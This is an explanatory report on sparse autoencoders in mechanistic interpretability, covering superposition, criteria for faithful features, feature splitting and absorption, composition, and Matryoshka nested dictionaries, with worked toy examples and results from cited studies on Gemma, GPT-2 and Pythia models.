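# Hierarchical and causal sparse autoencoders for decomposing neural network activations into features

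## What a sparse autoencoder does and what a faithful feature would be

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one, which are long lists of numbers with no obvious meaning. It rewrites each list as a sum of a few learned directions, each of which may correspond to something a person can name, such as French text or a mention of dogs. SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how neural networks compute their outputs, and researchers apply them mostly to language models. The directions are often easy to label, but it is harder to establish whether the network itself uses them. Two families of modified SAE aim to learn directions closer to the ones the network uses. Hierarchical SAEs build in a relation between general and specific concepts, such as dog and corgi. Causal SAEs learn from how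 altering the network's activations affects it.

### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each one through a stack of layers. At any point in the stack, the model's state for one token is a list of numbers called the activation vector. Geometrically, this vector is an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. Each layer also contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and the entries of its hidden activation vector are called neurons.

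Early interpretability work read such a vector one neuron at a time, but many neurons looked polysemantic, meaning that they responded to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples. One neuron in the image model Inception v1 responds to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. One neuron in a small language model responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

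The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features (concepts or directions that the network itself uses) than it has dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a minimal case, in which two features are stored in a single number. Each feature is either 0 or 1, and the stored number is $h = f_1 - f_2$. If $h$ is 1, the first feature is on, and if it is −1, the second is. The scheme fails only when both are on, because $h$ is then 0, just as it is when both are off. If each feature is on for one input in a hundred, independently, that happens once in ten thousand inputs. Sparse features can therefore share a dimension with few errors.

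A neuron that responds to more than one feature does not prove superposition, though. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features lie on perpendicular directions, rotated 45 degrees from the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features. The feature directions still don't overlap, and rotating them back onto the neuron axes fully recovers both features.

The case against neurons has weakened considerably during 2026. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs. In October Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that the field had misread its classic examples, and estimated that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron, taken separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in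 *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the model's output instead of what makes them fire, and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. However, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons must be kept on each token in 23 open models to leave their predictions almost unchanged. The share falls as models grow, but the number rises, and the largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. A description in terms of neurons can therefore be long even if each neuron is readable. The motive for SAEs is weaker than it looked in 2023, and rests more on getting short descriptions than on neurons being unreadable.

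### Encoder, decoder and sparsity

Let $x$ be an activation vector. An SAE has some number of units called latents, usually many more than $x$ has entries, and computes

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i\, d_i .$$

The left-hand equation is the encoder. It gives each latent a score, a weighted sum of the entries of $x$ plus a bias, and the function $\sigma$ turns most of the scores into zeros. A latent fires when its value $z_i$ is above zero. The right-hand equation is the decoder, which adds $z_i$ times the latent's own direction $d_i$ for every latent that fired. The full set of directions is the dictionary, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. (Many papers, *Towards Monosemanticity* among them, call the latents features. Keeping the words apart leaves room to ask whether a latent matches any feature of the network.)

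Training minimises the reconstruction error, the squared distance $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$. This is not enough on its own, because with more directions than dimensions the same vector can be written in infinitely many ways, most of them meaningless mixtures. So the SAE must also use few latents at a time. The usual measure is $L_0$, the average number of latents active on one input. There are three common ways to keep it low.

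The original recipe takes $\sigma$ to be the ReLU function, which replaces negative scores by zero, and adds a penalty on the sum of the latents' values:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i| .$$

A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. The penalty also lowers the values of latents that should be active. Bal (2026) measured this on a toy model in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* by fixing which latents were active and then choosing the best values for them. The values rose by 22.5% on average, and most of the error disappeared.

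Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the penalty and used TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest scores on each input and sets the rest to zero. This fixes $L_0$ at $k$. They trained TopK SAEs with up to 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations. The other alternative, JumpReLU, learns a threshold $\theta_i$ for each latent, sets scores below it to zero and leaves higher scores unchanged. Its training penalises the number of active latents, using an approximate gradient because a count has no useful gradient.

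A dictionary of three latents in two dimensions is enough to see the machinery work. Suppose that the first entry of $x$ records how strongly a text is French and the second how much it is about cooking, and that the network stores nothing else there. The dictionary holds

$$d_A = (1, 0), \qquad d_B = (0, 1), \qquad d_C = (0.6,\ 0.8).$$

In this example, the biases are zero, each latent's score is the dot product of $x$ with its direction, and the activation function is TopK with $k = 1$.

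| Text | Activation | Scores of A, B, C | Latent kept | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French news | (3, 0) | 3, 0, 1.8 | A | (3, 0) | 0 |
| French recipe | (3, 4) | 3, 4, 5 | C | (3, 4) | 0 |
| French restaurant review | (3, 1) | 3, 1, 2.6 | A | (3, 0) | 1 |

One could also write the recipe row, (3, 4), exactly as $3d_A + 4d_B$. This matches what the network stores but takes two latents instead of one, so the sparsity rule favours a single latent for "French recipe" over the two concepts it is made of. A penalty on the latents' values would favour the same choice, since $3 + 4 = 7$ is larger than 5. The reconstruction error is the same either way. Gao and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent could reconstruct everything perfectly and reveal no structure.

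### Ways of intervening on a network

To find out what a direction does, researchers change the activation along it and observe the output. Ablation sets a latent to zero, $z_i \leftarrow 0$, to test whether a behaviour disappears. Steering adds a multiple of the latent's direction to the activation, $x \leftarrow x + \alpha d_i$, to test whether the behaviour appears. An interchange intervention replaces part of the activation on one input with its value from another input. If that part encodes the language of the text, moving it from a French prompt into an English one should make the model continue in French without changing the topic.

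Researchers usually measure a change in output with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_t p(t) \log \frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$, where $p(t)$ and $q(t)$ are the probabilities that the original and altered networks give to $t$ as the next token. It is zero when the two sets of predictions are the same and increases as they differ more.

According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), ablation suggests that a latent is necessary, while steering suggests that it is sufficient in a given context. Both can push activations into regions that never occur in the network's ordinary use, so a single striking result is weak evidence without controls. Ablating one latent may also fail to remove a concept, because other latents can still carry it and the model may recover the same information from another token. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of how a chat model represents its personas, relies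 on steering in both directions for these reasons.

### Four things "faithful" can mean

Bricken and colleagues asked three things of a good decomposition. People should be able to say when each latent fires; they should be able to say what changing it does downstream, consistently with when it fires; and the latents together should account for much of what the layer does. Adding the quantity that SAEs actually minimise gives four separate meanings of "faithful". (Shi and colleagues draw finer lines, with six levels of claim that run from a concept's mere statistical presence in an activation to an account that predicts the results of new experiments.)

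**Close reconstruction** means that $\hat{x}$ lies near $x$. It is easy to measure, but it is weak evidence about the individual directions. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Korznikov and colleagues on synthetic data with 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. Two common kinds of SAE, each with 3,200 latents, explained about two thirds of the variance, yet only 3 of the true directions had a close match in the dictionary. The reconstruction score would not have revealed this failure. The design matters a great deal here, because plain TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions in the same setting.

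Squared error also weights a direction by how much it varies, which may have little to do with how much it matters. In another experiment that Shi and colleagues review, Gurnee and colleagues split a language model's vectors for concepts into a small component, with about 6 to 7% of the variance, and the remainder. When they swapped the small component for that of a second concept, the second concept was among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. The model is proprietary, and Shi and colleagues found no replication.

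**Preserved behaviour** means that the network's predictions stay the same when $\hat{x}$ replaces $x$. Researchers measure it by KL divergence or by downstream loss, the amount by which prediction gets worse. The same SAE can look good or bad depending on the measure. When Gao and colleagues put their largest SAE's reconstructions into GPT-4, the model kept 98.2% of the performance that is lost by setting the activations to zero. Zeroing the activations damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. By their preferred measure, GPT-4 with the reconstructions predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Both measures apply to the dictionary as a whole, so neither can show that any one latent is faithful.

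**Accurate firing** means that a latent is active whenever its concept is present and inactive otherwise. Gao and colleagues mention a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" fits every case in which it fires, and an automatic scoring method rated that label highly, but the latent doesn't fire on most other uses of the word. People who check a label only against the texts that activate a latent most strongly will miss such errors, because those texts don't include the inputs on which the latent should fire but doesn't.

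**Predictable control** means that changing a latent changes the output as its label implies. A latent can fire accurately without providing this control, because separate weights govern when it fires and how it affects the output. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes the encoder as the detecting half of an SAE and the decoder as the generating half.

The tests give different results on the French recipe. The SAE's reconstruction is exact, so replacing the activation with it cannot change the network's output. Latent A nevertheless fails the firing test, because it is inactive on a text that is plainly French. Ablating it there therefore does nothing. But it passes the steering test, since adding $2d_A$ moves the activation from (3, 4) to (5, 4), which is more French and no more about cooking. Ablating latent C removes the cooking along with the French.

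Bal found the same split in a trained SAE. The toy network there had 32 input features and 8 dimensions, and it kept 22 of the features. The better of two SAEs had a latent direction matching each of the 22, but two of these latents never fired in 500 trials with their feature present, despite cosine similarities of 0.9997 and 0.9998 (1 is an exact match). The network had stored pairs of features in opposite directions along one line, much like $h = f_1 - f_2$ above. The SAE learned one latent per line, and because a latent can only take positive values, it fired for only one feature in the pair. Across five such pairs, ablating the latent had no effect on the feature for which it did not fire, while steering the latent backwards moved that feature 143 to 310 times as much as the average of the others. This is a tiny model, chosen because its features are known, so its failure rate should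 not be generalized to language models.

In real language models, the separation is easier to see between what a latent fires on and what it controls. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, sampled 100 latents from each layer of two Gemma 2 models and listed the tokens that each latent's decoder direction most directly promotes. They then tested whether the latent fires on those tokens and whether steering with it makes the model more likely to produce them. One latent fires on the word "primary", but steering with it barely makes the model more likely to produce that word. Strong steering makes the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Another latent hardly ever fires on "hair", but steering with it produces fluent sentences about hair. Latents rarely scored high on both tests. Those in the first half of the network tended to detect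 tokens, and those in the last third tended to drive the output.

The "hair" latent may still be accurate. It may fire just before the word is due, in which case "hair comes next" would describe both its firing and its effect, and the error would be in the label. Such labeling errors probably account for some of the gap that Arad and colleagues measured. The "primary" latent works as a detector but is harder to defend as a tool for steering.

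Hierarchical SAEs are designed mainly to make latents fire accurately. Describing a corgi with a single "corgi" latent takes fewer latents than using both "dog" and "corgi", so the "dog" latent tends not to fire on corgis. Researchers call this failure feature absorption. Hierarchical SAEs build in a relation between the two latents that is meant to keep the "dog" latent active. Causal SAEs are designed to preserve the network's behaviour and allow predictable control of it. Some are trained end to end on the network's output when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and others on the effects of changing single latents.

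## Why sparsity makes general latents miss their special cases

The French recipe in the example above got its own latent because one active latent incurs a lower sparsity penalty than two. The same can happen whenever a specific concept always occurs with a general one, as elephants do with animals. In both cases, the SAE can represent the input with fewer active latents by learning directions that mix concepts, and a larger dictionary has room for more of these directions.

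### Feature splitting

As a dictionary grows, a general latent often breaks up into several specific ones, which is called feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found a latent in a small SAE that fired on base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. In a larger SAE, three latents covered the same text, one firing on letters, one on digits and one on encoded ASCII characters. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines a latent as split when the new latents together fire on roughly the same inputs as the old one, with little overlap between them.

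Splitting can be harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes an SAE with one latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". Anyone who needs "starts with L" can combine the two. Splitting matters more when the network itself uses the general concept. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) gives the example of a "punctuation mark" latent that splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks. Each of the three latents' directions then contains the punctuation direction, and no latent represents punctuation in general.

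*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) argues that the SAE objective splits hierarchies even when the network represents them, so split latents for punctuation or base64 don't imply that the network lacks a general concept of either.

### Absorption, step by step

In feature absorption, the general latent remains but fails to fire on some of the inputs it should cover. Suppose the network adds a direction $a$ to its activation when a text mentions an animal, and also adds a direction $e$ when the animal is an elephant. Both directions have length 1, and they are perpendicular. Elephants appear in 10% of inputs and other animals in 20%.

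The correct code has an animal latent with direction $a$ and an elephant latent with direction $e$, and both fire on elephants. The alternative code gives the elephant latent the direction $a + e$, so that it also supplies the animal part, and changes the animal latent's encoder weights from $a$ to $a - e$. On a giraffe, the animal latent's score is $(a - e)\cdot a = 1$, so it still fires. On an elephant, its score is $(a - e)\cdot(a + e) = 1 - 1 = 0$, so it does not fire.

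| Input | Share of inputs | Activation | Active in the correct code | Active in the absorbing code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elephant | 10% | $a + e$ | animal, elephant | elephant |
| Other animal | 20% | $a$ | animal | animal |
| No animal | 70% | 0 | none | none |

The correct code has an $L_0$ of 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, and the absorbing code has an $L_0$ of 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. Both reconstruct every input exactly. Any training rule that rewards sparsity therefore favours the absorbing code, whose "animal" latent means "animal other than an elephant".

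Gradient descent can also get there in small steps. Chanin and colleagues describe a family of codes between the two, with a parameter $\delta$ that runs from 0 (correct) to 1 (absorbing). The animal latent has encoder weights $a - \delta e$, and the elephant latent has the direction $e + \delta a$. On an elephant, the animal latent takes the value $1 - \delta$ and the elephant latent the value 1, so the reconstruction is

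$$(1-\delta)\,a + (e + \delta a) = a + e,$$

which is exact for every $\delta$. The average sum of the latents' values is $0.1\,(2 - \delta) + 0.2 = 0.4 - 0.1\,\delta$. A penalty on the values therefore falls steadily as absorption increases, with no barrier on the way.

The proof allows decoder directions of any length, and $e + \delta a$ is longer than 1. Many SAEs fix the length at 1, so the elephant latent must take a larger value. This makes the saving smaller, but at full absorption the sum is $0.1\sqrt{2} + 0.2 \approx 0.34$, still below 0.4. A TopK SAE has no penalty to reduce, but absorption frees one of its $k$ places for another latent, which lowers the reconstruction error.

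Chanin and colleagues also trained a small SAE on four known features. It recovered all four perfectly when they fired independently. When one feature fired only in the presence of another, the SAE learned the absorbing code for that pair but still recovered the other two correctly. Absorption can also occur when the hierarchy is imperfect. When the child appeared without its parent 5% of the time, the parent latent fired more weakly on shared inputs instead of not firing at all, which Chanin and colleagues call partial absorption.

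### Whether training has to end there

Dorrell's result assumes nothing about how the data arose, so it applies beyond the toy examples. In an optimal solution of the standard objective (squared error plus a penalty on the latents' values), no latent fires only while another is active. The correct code breaks this rule, because its elephant latent fires only when its animal latent does. Better optimisation would therefore not restore the missing cases. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) contains a related theorem that hierarchies of concepts produce absorption patterns at partial minima of the training loss, where changing the encoder alone or the decoder alone does not reduce the loss.

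Real training may not reach the solution that the theory predicts. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 SAEs on synthetic data with 256 known features in 64 dimensions. In most of the settings, some features could fire only together with a parent. None of the SAEs recovered all the features, and none had a latent that cleanly merged two of them, as the theory predicts for a parent and child. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but most latents pointed well away from any true feature. Another 3,300 runs with a more usual training procedure gave the same result.

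This limits what the theorems can predict about trained SAEs, but it is weak evidence against absorption. Plascencia's SAEs used the original ReLU recipe and were far from sparse. The densities he reports imply 75 to 123 active latents on an average input, while the data contained only four to eight active features. The elephant argument assumes an SAE that is already close to the true code and can still activate one fewer latent, and his SAEs were never that close. Whether SAEs for language models get that close is an empirical question.

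### The first-letter test

Detecting missing cases in a language model requires a concept whose presence is easy to check on every input, so Chanin and colleagues chose spelling. They gave the model Gemma-2-2B prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word whose first letter it had to give. Here "starts with S" is the parent and a particular word, such as "short", is the child. For comparison, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled activations, for each letter.

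In one SAE for layer 3, a general latent that fires on most tokens starting with S does not fire on "short". A latent for variants of that word fires instead. Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the general latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds about as much of the S direction to the activation. Ablating it had a far larger effect on the model's answer than ablating any other latent. After the researchers removed the S component from its direction, ablating it no longer had a significant effect. The "short" latent therefore carried the letter information in place of the general latent, and the model used that information to spell.

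To count such cases automatically, Chanin and colleagues followed four steps for each letter:

1. They found the latents that track the letter. A second or third latent counted if adding it raised a classifier's F1 score by more than 0.03 (F1 combines false alarms and misses, and 1 is perfect). A harmless split into "l" and "L" therefore did not register as absorption.
2. They collected the tokens that the probe classified correctly but on which all of these latents were silent.
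3. On each of those tokens, they estimated how much ablating each latent would lower the model's score for the correct letter, relative to its average score for the other letters.
4. They counted a case of absorption if the latent with the largest effect had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect exceeded the next largest by at least 1.0.

The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of tokens the probe classified correctly. It is probably an underestimate, because it leaves out parents that fire weakly and cases where several latents share the parent's direction. The metric also stops working after layer 17, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will answer, so ablations at the original word have little effect.

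The researchers applied the metric to hundreds of SAEs. Most came from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection, in widths of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. The researchers trained others on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Every SAE showed absorption, and the rate was higher in wider and sparser ones. Letter latents missed many cases in SAEs with a low $L_0$. Letting more latents fire reduced absorption, but the letter latents in SAEs with a high $L_0$ fired on many wrong tokens. None of the SAEs classified first letters as well as the probes did.

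Those rates are now mainly of historical interest because Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) changed the metric. Their *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, extends it to all layers, to parents that fire weakly and to cases where several latents absorb together. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, each with about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, and confirmed that absorption falls as $L_0$ rises and worsens with dictionary size. The worsening appeared in every design but was only slight in Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of increasing size.

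This is good evidence for the trends in Gemma-2-2B, but it is still based on spelling. The results looked substantially different in the much smaller Pythia-160M, which Karvonen and colleagues attribute to weaker representations of such concepts. It is also unclear how noisy the scores are. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that two of SAEBench's general quality scores should not be used at all, but left the absorption score out of the audit because it diagnoses one specific failure.

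Bussmann and colleagues found one example of the same effect that doesn't involve spelling, in a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and the names "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent.

### When children collapse into their parent

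A high price on active latents can also have the opposite result, in which the specific latents disappear and the general one remains. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, worked out when this becomes the cheaper option. They consider several children of one parent that are active together, such as apple, banana and pear. Each child has the direction $u_i = v + \alpha r_i$, where $v$ is the shared "fruit" direction, $r_i$ is specific to the child, and $\alpha$ sets how much the children differ from the parent. The directions $v$ and $r_i$ have length 1 and are all perpendicular. With $k$ children active, the activation is

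$$x = k\,v + \alpha\,(r_1 + \dots + r_k).$$

Let $\lambda$ be the cost of each active latent, in the same units as squared error. (It is a charge per latent, unlike the penalty on values above.) Using one latent for each child reconstructs $x$ exactly, at a total cost of $k\lambda$. Using a single fruit latent reconstructs only $k\,v$. The missing part consists of $k$ perpendicular pieces of length $\alpha$, so the squared error is $k\alpha^2$ and the total cost is $k\alpha^2 + \lambda$. The two costs are equal when $\lambda(k-1) = k\alpha^2$, which gives the boundary

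$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

For $k = 3$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the boundary is $0.25 \times 3/2 = 0.375$. Three child latents give a lower loss than the single fruit latent only when the sparsity penalty is below this value. The boundary is 0.5 with two active children and approaches 0.25 with many, so larger groups collapse into a single latent at a lower penalty.

Zhang and colleagues call this collapse "absorption", but Chanin and colleagues use the term differently. In the collapse, the dictionary keeps "fruit" and loses "apple", whereas in Chanin's sense it keeps both, but "fruit" doesn't fire on apples. The formula cannot predict absorption in Chanin's sense. The elephant example has only one active child, and for $k = 1$ the shared latent never gives a lower loss, whatever the sparsity penalty, yet the animal latent still doesn't fire. In the rest of this report, "absorption"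 has Chanin's meaning.

The evidence for the boundary is mixed. On synthetic data, the predicted and observed boundaries agreed within 15% in all 30 settings, but this mostly confirms the algebra, because the check compared the same two losses as the prediction. TopK SAEs trained on such data are a better test, and they switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, all with families of 16 children, the SAEs kept both the parent direction and some child-specific directions.

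Zhang and colleagues tested a real model, Pythia-160m, using public SAEs and families of nouns from WordNet, a database of English word relations. They preregistered the prediction that families with a lower estimated boundary would more often share one dominant latent, with a correlation of −0.6 or below. The correlation was +0.41. They traced this largely to family size and devised a new measure, which compares how well the dictionary's directions match the parent and the children. Without changing the measure further, they tested it on new families and found correlations of −0.605 in layer 6 and −0.914 in layer 11. Random groupings of children did not reproduce these correlations. The second test was fair, but the measure was designed after the first test failed, and the result covers a single small model.

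They also added a family's parent direction to the activation in layer 6 and measured the change in the model's score for the parent category. The median change was +0.0523, compared with −0.0474 for the reversed direction and almost no change for random directions. Adding a child direction also gave +0.0523. The family's directions therefore influence the output, but the experiment cannot separate the parent's effect from its children's. This is unsurprising if every child direction contains the parent direction, as in the theory.

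### Composition and the search for a right size

The comparison behind $\lambda_c$ leaves out a third option. A latent whose direction is the whole sum for apple, banana and pear would reconstruct the input exactly with a sparsity penalty of only $\lambda$, which beats both alternatives for any $\lambda$. But each combination needs its own latent, and there are many combinations. This is less of an obstacle for larger dictionaries.

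The French recipe latent is an example of feature composition, in which one latent represents a combination of concepts. Composition doesn't require a hierarchy. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) illustrates the effect of dictionary size with three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six latents must represent a blue square with two active latents, "blue" and "square", while a dictionary of nine can have a latent for each combination and needs only one active.

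To see whether this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of a first one. The first SAE was trained on activations from the language model GPT-2 Small and had 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction. It decomposed a latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. We would expect the last of these under absorption, because if an "Einstein" latent keeps a "starts with E" latent from firing, the "Einstein" decoder direction has to include the "starts with E" direction.

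The decompositions are incomplete, accounting for 55% of the variance in the directions. Given descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, against 20% by chance. The four wrong options were random latents, however, so a rough resemblance would often have been enough. The meta-SAE is also trained for sparsity, so its meta-latents may be composites too. The firmer finding is that meta-latents closely resembled the latents of a small SAE trained directly on GPT-2's activations. Many latents in the large dictionary are therefore combinations of directions that a smaller one already contains.

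Using a small dictionary instead would leave out some features. Leask and colleagues moved latents one at a time from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the latent had added something new, and if it got worse, the latent duplicated what was already there. Latents that resembled nothing in the smaller SAE tended to improve the reconstruction. Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in an SAE half its size, including one for the phrase "make sure". Small dictionaries can also mix correlated features into one latent, a failure that *Feature Hedging* (2025) examines.

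Bricken and colleagues suggested that a large enough SAE might find the network's true features. These results make it unlikely that increasing an SAE's size alone would achieve this. A larger dictionary adds concepts that a smaller one lacks, but it also adds composites and makes more holes in its general latents. Dorrell's analysis of very wide dictionaries gives no reason to expect the process to settle, because the optimal solution keeps dividing the data until every distinct direction among the activations has its own latent. Leask and colleagues tested only two language models and no very large SAEs, and they leave open whether a single correct set of features exists. They recommend trying several sizes and keeping the one that works best for the task.

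## Nested dictionaries and step-by-step encoding

Leask and colleagues recommend training SAEs of several sizes and keeping the most useful one. This takes a lot of compute, and the user must still choose between intact general latents and detailed specific ones. Several newer designs are meant to provide both in one dictionary. They put general latents before specific ones, either in the dictionary itself or in the order the encoder picks them, but they don't record which latent is the parent of which.

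### Several dictionaries in one

A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, trains several dictionaries of increasing size at once, each containing all the smaller ones. Bussmann and colleagues number the latents and choose a set $\mathcal{M}$ of sizes, the largest of which is the full dictionary. For each size $m$, they reconstruct the activation from the first $m$ latents alone and add up the errors:

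$$\hat{x}_m = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i \le m} z_i\, d_i, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2 .$$

The usual sparsity rule still applies, and a small extra term revives latents that have stopped firing. Early latents take part in every reconstruction, so they have to be useful without the later ones.

The elephant example shows what this changes. As before, elephants appear in 10% of inputs and other animals in 20%, and the activation is $a + e$ for an elephant and $a$ for any other animal. Suppose the inner dictionary holds only the animal latent and the full dictionary holds both latents.

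| | Correct code | Absorbing code |
|---|---|---|
| Inner error on an elephant | $\lVert (a+e) - a \rVert^2 = 1$ | $\lVert (a+e) - 0 \rVert^2 = 2$ |
| Average inner error | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Average error of the full dictionary | 0 | 0 |
| $L_0$ of the full dictionary | 0.4 | 0.3 |

An ordinary SAE's loss includes only the last two rows, which favour absorption. The Matryoshka loss adds 0.10 when the animal latent doesn't fire, because the inner dictionary has no elephant latent to compensate.

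This discourages absorption without ruling it out. In the intermediate codes described earlier, the animal latent takes the value $1 - \delta$ on elephants, and the inner error on elephants is $1 + \delta^2$, which barely rises while $\delta$ is small. If the loss at both levels also includes a penalty $\lambda$ on the latents' values, the part that depends on $\delta$ is $0.1\,\delta^2 - 0.2\,\lambda\delta$, which is lowest at $\delta = \lambda$. So with a small penalty, the animal latent fires slightly too weakly on elephants instead of not firing at all.

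In their toy model, Bussmann and colleagues draw ten prefix lengths for every batch from a distribution that favours short prefixes, and always include the full dictionary. For the larger language model Gemma-2-2B, they use five fixed prefix lengths: 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. In a smaller comparison on Gemma-2-2B, random lengths did about as well as fixed ones, with slightly lower scores on two tests.

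The Gemma SAEs use BatchTopK, which keeps the highest scores across a batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active latents than others. BatchTopK selects once from the full dictionary, and the inner reconstructions leave out the later latents. In one SAE with 36,864 latents and an $L_0$ of 32, an average of 22 active latents per token came from the inner dictionary made up of the first 2,304.

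### Results on Gemma and TinyStories

On synthetic data with a known tree of features, an ordinary SAE's parent latents stopped firing when their children fired, while a Matryoshka SAE's parent latents stayed active. The same pattern appeared in the "Lily" example from TinyStories, the small model trained on children's stories, though this is only one example. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue", and its latent for female words still fired on both names.

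The main evidence comes from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Bussmann and colleagues trained their SAEs on 500 million tokens and compared them with six other designs from SAEBench, using the same data in the same order. At an $L_0$ of 40, the comparison with plain BatchTopK was:

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
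| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

The fall in absorption is large. Absorption reduces the number of active latents, so preventing it should make reconstruction slightly worse at the same $L_0$. The language model's predictions worsened less than the explained variance suggests. At higher $L_0$, the downstream loss was about the same for both designs.

Matryoshka SAEs also showed less composition than BatchTopK SAEs. Bussmann and colleagues trained meta-SAEs on the decoder directions of both. The meta-SAEs explained 55% of the variance in the BatchTopK directions but only 42% in the Matryoshka directions, so the Matryoshka latents share less with one another.

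Three SAEBench tests check whether single latents are more useful as a result. Sparse probing finds the latent that best predicts a label, such as a person's profession or the language of a text, and trains a simple classifier on it. Across 35 such tasks, Matryoshka SAEs beat BatchTopK at every sparsity level, and beat all the other designs when few latents were active.

The other two tests erase a concept. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as a dataset in which every nurse is a woman. The researchers ablate the latents that encode gender and check whether the classifier gets better at recognising the profession. In targeted probe perturbation, they ablate the latents for one class and check whether only that class's classifier gets worse. Matryoshka SAEs scored considerably higher than every other design on both tests. Both tests measure the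 effect on classifiers that read the activations, so they don't show that the language model's own output would change as selectively.

When Bussmann and colleagues increased the number of latents from about 4,000 to 65,000, almost all of the Matryoshka scores improved or held steady, while other designs often got worse. Training with five levels takes about 50% longer.

The method brought no clear gain on models trained only to play chess and Othello, and it did somewhat worse than other designs above an $L_0$ of about 150. Bussmann and colleagues partly attribute this to the chess model's activations having only 512 dimensions. They reasonably give more weight to the results on Gemma, but the board-game models were the only trained networks in the study with a predefined list of features to check against.

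Researchers have since applied the method to larger models. The public Gemma Scope 2 collection covers Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and its SAEs combine JumpReLU with a Matryoshka loss, according to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026).

### Feature hedging

The Matryoshka loss relies on a small dictionary learning clean general latents, but *Feature Hedging* shows that small dictionaries often don't learn them. An SAE without a separate latent for a feature can lower its reconstruction error by mixing part of that feature into a latent for a correlated feature.

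Consider the inner dictionary again, with its single animal latent. Suppose that the latent fires with value 1 on every animal and has the direction $a + c\,e$, where $c$ is the amount of elephant mixed in. The squared error is $(1-c)^2$ on elephants and $c^2$ on other animals, so the average inner error is

$$0.1\,(1-c)^2 + 0.2\,c^2 .$$

The clean direction, $c = 0$, gives an error of 0.10. The error is lowest at $c = 1/3$, where it is $0.044 + 0.022 \approx 0.067$. This value of $c$ is the share of animals that are elephants, and $a + \tfrac{1}{3}e$ is the average activation over all animal texts. The inner loss is therefore lower for a latent that represents the average animal than for one that represents the animal feature. Steering a text about giraffes with the average-animal latent would also push it a little towards elephants.

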